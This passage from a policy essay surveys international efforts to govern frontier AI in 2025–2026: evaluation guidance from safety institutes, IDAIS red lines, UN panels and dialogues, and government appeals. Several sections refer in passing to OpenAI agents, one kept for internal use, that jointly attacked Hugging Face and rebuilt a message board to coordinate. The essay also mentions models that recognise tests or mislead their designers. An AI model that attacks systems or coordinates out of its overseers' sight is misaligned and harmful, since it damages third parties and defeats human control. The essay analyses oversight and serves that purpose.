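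In July 2026 the network turned some of these lessons into its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers in the same way. Whether to give the models the same prompts and settings depends on what the evaluators want to learn. To learn how a particular prompt performs, they should hold it constant. To learn the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another, and they should record every change.

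This is sensible, and it matters for capability thresholds, because a threshold for dangerous abilities would have to refer to the most a model can do. But the guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. It would therefore have been little help in assessing the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

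The institutes also have to decide how much to publish about their tests. Others can repeat a test only if they know its details. But developers can train future models on published questions, and questions about weapons could help someone build one. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about their aims and methods but keep hazardous test material secret.

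### Who controls the tests

Shared methods do not give every member an equal part in testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each institute did in the three exercises. The countries that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya translated and graded Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten fraud tasks. There is no record that it ran a model in either exercise, and its tasks were scored with other people's software.

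Money only partly explains this, because Canada, a rich country, apparently ran no models either. Adan, Robert Trager and their colleagues do not know whether the two countries chose these roles. Either way, the roles matter for an international institution, because a Kenyan regulator who doubted a result from Singapore would need computing power and access to the model to check it. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test.

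They also found no joint exercise after July 2025. The network has since met and published guidance, but sixteen months is a long gap when models change so fast.

### What the report and the network could do for a larger institution

The network is fairly close to what an international body would need for measurement. It has agreed on some methods and found many of the practical problems, and its members employ people who know how to run the tests. With a budget and regular exercises on agents, it could write the standard tests that a capability threshold refers to. The report could help governments judge whether the evidence justifies moving a threshold. Someone else would have to set the threshold and decide what happens when a model reaches it.

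Neither the report nor the network of institutes runs an incident reporting system, protects model weights or has authority to stop a model. The report can describe a pattern in published incidents, but only months later. If an institute warns a developer about what it finds, the developer may ignore the warning.

Critics of relying on either project point out that companies decide what outsiders may see. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and a report based on published research cannot include what they withhold. The joint tests mostly used open models, so they needed little permission, but that choice also meant governments learned nothing from them about unreleased models.

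The institutes have gained some access to models by asking. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American institute access to new models before and after release, though the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

Such access can easily end. In 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had judged the models secure. It reversed that instruction in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. Britain has the best-funded institute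 and is a close American ally, so institutes in other countries can hardly expect better treatment.

Defenders of the network reply that binding rules need agreed measurements first. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, compares present AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants to strengthen the network and link it to the UN's scientific panel. The panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

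Finlay is right about thresholds. If two competent laboratories can test the same model and get very different scores, a law that bans models above a certain score will be unfair or easy to evade. The argument is much weaker when applied to a right of access, because institutes cannot learn to test unreleased agents by practising on older open models. The EU has acted before the methods are settled. The Commission's power to demand access took effect only weeks after the network finished its first guidance, and the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, although researchers are still working out how to achieve this.

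## Expert meetings that propose institutions

The International AI Safety Report avoids recommending policy, but some of the scientists who wrote it have recommended policy elsewhere. They have held dialogues between Chinese and Western researchers, advised former presidents of the UN General Assembly, and helped Singapore draw up a research agenda. Many of them signed a public call for AI red lines. They took part as individuals, so they could name institutions that diplomats had avoided naming.

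### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days to agree on and sign a short statement. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. IDAIS's *Oxford Statement* (2023) calls for mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits and procedures for immediate shutdown.

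They went further in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should unduly seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

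The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and could sell AI on global markets only if their regulations passed "an international audit". This condition resembles the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues had proposed the year before.

The Beijing rule on cyberattacks forbids an ability, so a regulator would not have to wait for an attack before acting. But someone has to show that a model lacks the ability, and testing cannot do that reliably. Under this rule, OpenAI's doubts about Astra's hacking abilities alone would have counted against the model.

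Six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists spent three days in Venice working out how to enforce the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "an international body to bring together AI safety authorities". States would use this body to agree on registration, incident reporting, emergency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response.

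The Venice signatories also wanted developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. International funds would pay for safety and verification research and grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research.

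The group's most recent statement came from Shanghai, where it met from July 22 to 25, 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports in *Special Edition*. A post on the Chinese portal NetEase adds that they wanted frontier models to pass safety evaluations, some by third parties, before deployment.

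The network of safety institutes was launched two months after the Venice meeting, but governments had already planned it in Seoul. It brings safety authorities together but does not prepare for emergencies. It also leaves out China, whose participation is the main reason to pay attention to IDAIS. Nobody has set up the international audit.

### A panel for former UN presidents

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, although the Council, unlike the Lords, cannot delay a law. The Council convened a panel on AGI, chaired by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. Its members included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

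The panel reported in May 2025. UNCPGA (2025) notes that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, but everyone on the panel thought it might well be within the decade. In The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel asks the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and to consider four steps:

- a global observatory that would follow progress towards AGI and warn governments early
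- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI

The observatory would help measure dangerous capabilities, and certification would require independent access to models. A convention could make thresholds binding. The panel was more cautious about the agency and asked only for a study, perhaps because the agency is the hardest of the four to create.

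NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* overstated the report's authority by presenting it as a warning from the United Nations, although no member state had approved it. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) recounts that the Council discussed the report at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, along with UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Glenn was still briefing the Council on the subject a year after the report came out, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

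The UN's new scientific panel could do some of the observatory's work, but governments had committed to creating it before Glenn's panel reported. Neither the convention nor the certification system has been created. The idea of studying an agency has gained more support. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for AI, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Glenn's panel may have helped make the idea respectable, but OpenAI's runaway agents probably helped more.

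### A research agenda from Singapore

Singapore asked experts the easier question of what safety researchers should work on. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to the OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that at the New Delhi summit, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named an update as a priority for the following year. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in May 2026 to work on the update, and the new edition came out in July.

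Casper and Mindermann (2026) drafted *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent the draft to a fourteen-member steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. They aimed for points of broad agreement and report no vote. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

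The Consensus leaves out research on policy, so it proposes no international institution. But much of the research it recommends would produce tools for one. Priorities that recur across its subjects include agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. MIRI's draft treaty relies on hardware of this kind. The 2026 edition also makes society's resilience to AI failures a main area of research, because efforts to prevent them have left gaps.

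The contributors want secure systems that alert outside authorities when a company internally uses a model that crosses a regulatory threshold. This item looks especially well chosen because, in the month they published it, a model that OpenAI kept for internal use led the attack on Hugging Face.

The contributors also recognise that research will not be enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Casper and Mindermann report that investment in making AI more capable still outpaces investment in making it safe, two years after the IDAIS scientists in Beijing asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

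### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a petition launched at the UN in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre organised it with 20 partner organisations, according to CeSIA's press release. People and organisations of some standing can sign, and the organisers check each signature. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

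They asked governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers imagine a treaty with a list of prohibitions, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. The call therefore mainly proposes thresholds, with independent evaluation to enforce them.

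The signatories did not agree on which red lines to set. The organisers give ten examples and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Six concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. The other four, which overlap heavily with the Beijing list, concern how AI systems behave.

Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* mocks the campaign because it asks governments to agree only on extreme examples that everyone already thinks are bad. The organisers describe red lines in similar terms, as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. But the examples are more restrictive than they look. One would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them, which, read strictly, would rule out the most capable open models. The Chinese company Z.ai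 (formerly Zhipu) signed the call even though it publishes such models.

### What governments did before the deadline

With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines or begun to negotiate a treaty. The organisers had suggested working towards these goals through a series of meetings during the year, and at most of them governments or experts produced something related but weaker.

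States could have endorsed initial red lines in New Delhi in February, but the declaration contains none. The organisers also hoped that the UN's scientific panel would write a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. The panel published a brief in September on AI safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The organisers also wanted a coalition of willing countries, and Finland and Norway formed one. Its members want an institution that can convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not set any thresholds.

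On November 9, nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It was the nearest thing to a red line. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This covers part of what the campaign wanted, and the limit to models "within their control" avoids the problem with open models. But the declaration bans nothing, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

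The companies' positions have shifted somewhat. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not endorsed the call at its launch. In Paris fourteen months later, both companies accepted independent evaluation, though only "where appropriate".

In September 2026 the organisers changed their emphasis and issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect. The signatories ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it is safe. Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the signatories want a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also urge states to open negotiations immediately. A limit on self-improvement is narrower and easier to test than ten examples of red lines, but self-improvement will be difficult to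 define now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code.

The deadline has in effect moved, because at the end of the summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

### Where the proposals overlap

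| Institution or rule | Who names it | Requirement it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds or red lines | IDAIS, the AGI panel and the red lines call; a research topic in Singapore | Capability thresholds |
| Independent audits or certification | IDAIS, the AGI panel and the red lines call; a research topic in Singapore | Independent access |
| A new international body | IDAIS (a forum of safety authorities), the AGI panel (a study of a UN agency) and the red lines call (an inspectorate) | Thresholds and verification |
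| A binding treaty | The AGI panel and the red lines call; IDAIS refers more loosely to multilateral agreements | Making thresholds binding |
| Shared incident reporting | IDAIS; a research topic in Singapore | Incident reporting |
| Market access that depends on an international audit | Only IDAIS | Enforcing thresholds |
| International funds for safety and verification research | Only IDAIS | Measurement and verification |
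| An observatory for AGI | Only the AGI panel | Measurement and early warning |

The experts agree most about thresholds and independent checks, and much less about the body that would run them. A UN agency, a forum where regulators exchange information, and an inspectorate that visits data centres would need very different powers, budgets and members. None of the proposed institutions is mainly meant to protect model weights from theft.

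Closing markets to countries that fail an audit seems the most practical method of enforcement, but it appears only in the IDAIS statements. The red lines organisers mention penalties under national law but say little about what would happen to a state that refuses to join.

### How much agreement among invited experts proves

If half of all AI researchers favoured an international inspectorate and an organiser picked 20 of them at random, the chance that all 20 would be in favour is about one in a million, so a unanimous statement would be strong evidence of wide support. If the organiser invited only people known to favour the idea, unanimity would be certain and would be no evidence of what other researchers think. None of the four groups chose its participants at random. People who thought the idea mistaken had little reason to attend, and a petition records only the people who support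 it.

The four efforts also share participants, so they are not four separate confirmations. Bengio, Russell and Xue took part in all four, and at least seven of the fourteen members of Singapore's steering committee also signed the red lines call. The campaign's organisers report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, came up independently at each of their workshops. But they convened the workshops themselves, and their examples already include those dangers.

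Such agreement still has some value, because IDAIS shows that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can sign the same specific text, including one that calls for audits of national regulation. Their signatures don't commit the Chinese or US government, but they weaken the claim that the two sides cannot describe the danger in the same words. The experts also chose well which dangers to warn about. The Beijing scientists warned about autonomous cyberattacks more than two years before OpenAI's agents carried one out.

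Expertise also counts for more on some questions than on others. A hundred specialists who say that models can recognise tests are reporting on something they study, but most of them are outside their field when they recommend a UN agency. A smaller group of treaty lawyers and former inspectors might give better advice on that. The Singapore Consensus is the most reliable of the four because it stays closest to its contributors' field, but it also contains the least about institutions.

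There is little evidence from wider groups. The 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences covered how badly advanced AI could turn out, but not which international bodies should govern it. Glenn's project was more relevant. It put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts and assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. A sample of that size is useful for collecting ideas but too small to measure support for them. Even a random sample of 55 would have a margin of error of about 13 points for a result of 50 percent, and these experts were not a random sample.

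A much larger group, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well and might lose money if it slowed down, which makes their request more persuasive than most. But this too is a petition, and it does not record how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. It also does not propose an institution to use the tools.

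Governments may have other priorities. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first and that only governments put building their own capacity first. An institution that offered governments computing power and trained staff along with its safety rules would probably attract more members than one that offered only rules.

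## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2024, the UN's advisers proposed combining safety work with help for poorer countries. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened them as the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* reports that the body held more than 50 consultation sessions around the world and received written submissions from over 150 organisations.

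### Seven recommendations, but no agency

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommends seven new arrangements:

- an international scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, between governments and other groups
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and civil society would compare technical standards and look for gaps
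- a network of training centres offering expertise, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
- a framework of principles for managing the data that trains AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest

The scientific panel, the policy dialogue and the standards exchange could all help with safety, but none would have the power to inspect or stop a model. The training network and the fund are mainly about access.

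The advisers considered an international AI agency but decided not to propose one yet. They did not know whether the hopeful or the catastrophic forecasts were more accurate, and they expected a large institution to be hard to build. They preferred to connect existing bodies and add a little central support. But they wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

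This was a reasonable position in 2024, but one weakness has since become clear. The advisers described the condition for changing course only in general terms, so readers cannot determine from their report whether the Hugging Face break-in met it.

### How states set up the two bodies

In September 2024, days after the advisers reported, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Agreeing on the details took months of negotiations (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

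The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out what each body does.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it does | Writes one report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects | Meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva and New York by turns |
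| Who leads it | Two co-chairs elected by the members | Two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president |
| What it produces | Findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it | A summary written by the co-chairs |
| What it may not do | Study military AI, set rules or enforce them | Discuss military AI, regulate or enforce |

In both cases one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

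The panel's job is to analyse existing research. It has no laboratory and no right to demand information from companies, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers publish. The Assembly gave it no budget of its own. The UN supports it from existing resources, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have also contributed.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them. The Assembly had barred UN employees, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or employer, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members come from Africa, whereas only three African governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

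The Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its government had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote six months earlier. The two American scientists can still serve because members do not represent their governments. In March the panel elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

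### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations. By then, its members had held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. UN officials do not review or approve the findings. The members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point.

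The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers farming, schools, jobs, children's rights and neglected languages, a much broader scope than that of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The panel's main conclusion about advanced AI is that its abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel warns that high scores can mislead because models may have memorised published answers. METR provides better evidence by measuring the length of the software tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled every 6.6 months until late 2024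 and every 4.6 months after that. METR's November 2026 estimate of about 3.6 months supports the panel's view that progress might be accelerating.

American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and companies produced 91 percent of all 107. Nvidia holds at least 80 percent of the chip design market, which is as concentrated as chip manufacturing and the supply of chipmaking machines. A familiar estimate is that the United States has 75 percent of AI computing power and China has 15 percent, but it covers only the 500 largest known clusters, so the true shares could differ.

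The panel concludes from these numbers that countries using foreign models can get access to AI and still lose practical control over its standards, because private firms make most decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model. It therefore distinguishes access from the capacity to shape how AI develops, which takes skilled people, computing power and competent regulators. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff.

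**Independent testing.** Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft undergo standard outside assessment, but assurance that AI is safe depends largely on companies' goodwill. The panel also doubts that better tests would be enough without better access. Some promising methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the company grants deeper access.

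The panel warned that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge when several agents interact, and an incident that same month supported the warning. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together during tests meant for single agents.

The panel describes the dilemma of whether to act on thin evidence or wait for more as "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests that change as models improve, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. These would shorten the wait for evidence but not eliminate it. One solution is to decide in advance which test results will trigger which actions. The panel could explain that option, but its mandate does not allow it to tell states where to set the thresholds.

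Guterres, who was free to take a side, told governments at the launch "do not wait," according to UN News (2026).

The panel's account of the dilemma and its passage on developers' goodwill both cite the International AI Safety Report. The two reports share sources and a chair, so a government should not count them as independent assessments. The UN report adds a wider group of scientists who accept the same conclusion, including members from China, Russia, India and Iran.

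The panel came close to giving advice on institutions. It found that companies, governments and scientists already meet at summits, in standards bodies and in the network of safety institutes, but that each venue is partial and ad hoc. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous discussion. This may be correct, but a UN panel is not the most neutral judge of whether the UN should have a larger role.

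### Shorter briefs between the reports

Because a yearly report is slow for this subject, the Assembly allowed the panel to issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. In July the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, with others possible on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Loss of control was not among these examples, but it was a subject of the brief published in September. This shows that the panel can change its plans, and do so quickly by UN standards.

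The brief on governance instruments could be the most useful of those still planned. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that they rarely include ways to measure their own effects. If the brief could show which of them change what developers do, states designing an international body would have much better evidence. But the panel can only analyse existing research, which it describes as thin on this question.

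### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' figures: more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, more than four in five of the world's governments attended, far more than endorsed any of the summit declarations.

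The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small states as an attempt to move discussions of AI governance away from the usual Western governments. Tammsaar hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). San Francisco is where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

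The organisers proposed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Advanced AI came up in the safety session. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, session co-chair Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI recalled that Guterres, in a speech the day before, had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

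This request did not make it into the main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
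3. Human rights matter at every stage of an AI system's life, especially the protection of children.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of the four areas is specifically about advanced AI. The wording mentions risks once but never frontier models, testing, thresholds or loss of control. The second area and much of the first are about access and development. The other two would apply equally to a simple program that sorts job applications.

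The balance reflects governments' written submissions, which prioritised building capacity. Other groups wanted more on safety. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome, but the four areas contain none.

Supporters of the development agenda have reason to be dissatisfied as well. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had called for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The second area describes investment as essential but specifies no amount or donor. The global fund that the advisers recommended in 2024 was still only a proposal when the panel mentioned it in July.

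The Dialogue took place next to the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. One complaint about a body with a similar name, the AI for Good Global Commission, is that it leaves out civil society. If it does, it would have a narrower range of opinions and, without groups like METR and Redwood Research, less experience of checking what companies report.

### Legitimacy and speed

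The best argument for the UN is that nearly every country takes part. According to figures the panel cites from the UN's trade and development agency, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are absent from the major discussions on AI governance. Their absence affects which dangers get attention. A forum of rich countries could easily overlook two problems the panel describes. A machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and safeguards against misuse may miss local frauds, such as scams on East African mobile-money platforms.

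Wide membership also has practical benefits. A warning about an attack by AI agents should reach every country whose computers might be targets. A certification scheme works better when more governments recognise it, and they are more likely to recognise a standard they helped to discuss.

The panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. If the length of task that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months, the range the panel gives, it grew between 8-fold and 38-fold in that time. Diplomacy took up most of the 21 months, as states negotiated the resolution, collected applications and appointed the members. The scientists first met on March 3 and published four months later.

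The timing in July was also unlucky. Three thousand people discussed AI governance at the Dialogue in Geneva. By the day after it closed, OpenAI's agents had rebuilt the message board they used to organise, and no part of the UN had any way to find out.

The UN's inability to bind the United States may be a bigger problem than its slowness. The General Assembly does not always need consensus. It appointed the panel over American objections, and it could vote in the same way for a declaration on thresholds or even for a new agency. But Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, which voted against the appointment. Even a large majority could not give a new agency access to American models.

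Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) gives a similar reason for scepticism. Many countries have to choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, and control neither. The Geneva meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House thinks this might help with some of the issues but cannot make up for the technological imbalance.

The summits outside the UN have not bound the leading powers either, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement just as it opposed the panel. But smaller groups have at least produced tests and published safety frameworks, while the Dialogue has produced only a summary. The UN seems better suited to spreading a standard than to writing the first version. A few countries with safety institutes could draft common thresholds within months. Other governments could then use the Dialogue to question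 the thresholds, ask for help applying them and decide whether to adopt them.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit, and has a stronger mandate than the first. Its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. States will have to accept a text, whereas in Geneva the co-chairs could just summarize what they had heard. Their acceptance would give the text more authority, but requiring it also gives every reluctant government a chance to weaken the text.

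New co-chairs are already preparing the second Global Dialogue. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, advises them to build the consultations around the panel's findings. The centre's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a more ambitious result, a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" that would be a single framework with annexes governments could negotiate separately. One part would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would link governance to fair access.

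The annexes are a sensible idea because states could finish the part on testing without waiting for agreement on money. The link to access would also give poorer countries a reason to care about the testing. Guterres's call for a framework to manage AI risks is an obvious subject for the consultations, although his successor will have to take it up after his term ends in December 2026.

The co-chairs' text will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, where states may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. States could give the panel the right to request information from developers through the developers' governments, allow the Dialogue to meet at short notice after a serious incident, or let either body lapse.

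## The international appeals of September to November 2026

The main conclusions of the Geneva Dialogue left out frontier models, but governments soon returned to the subject. Between September 21 and November 23, 2026, Finland and Norway, then France, and then the UN and Barbados each published an appeal for better control of the most advanced AI.

### Évian and the September statements

G7 leaders met AI executives in June at their summit in Évian, France. Shortly before the summit, Canada's Prime Minister had listed "robust coordination on AI safety" among France's priorities, along with global economic imbalances and economic security. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by September some of the most urgent warnings were coming from people who build the models.

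Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The post got 153 million views in 36 hours. A few hours after it appeared, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

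Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic had long hoped that companies would compete to be the safest. Amodei wrote that more caution than this was needed after the past few months, because commercial competition makes loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism more likely. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

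Each side's view suits its business to some extent. Nvidia earns more when companies train more models, and a general slowdown would keep Anthropic and OpenAI among the leading AI companies. That month, both sides signed President Trump's voluntary pact, which does not restrict the speed of AI development.

The three appeals call for testing, reporting and oversight. They don't call for rules that also bind competitors abroad, which a real slowdown would need.

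### The call by Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on September 21, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. In speeches at that session, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

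The official text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes a separate demand of each of three groups:

- Companies should write transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
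- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution. It would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

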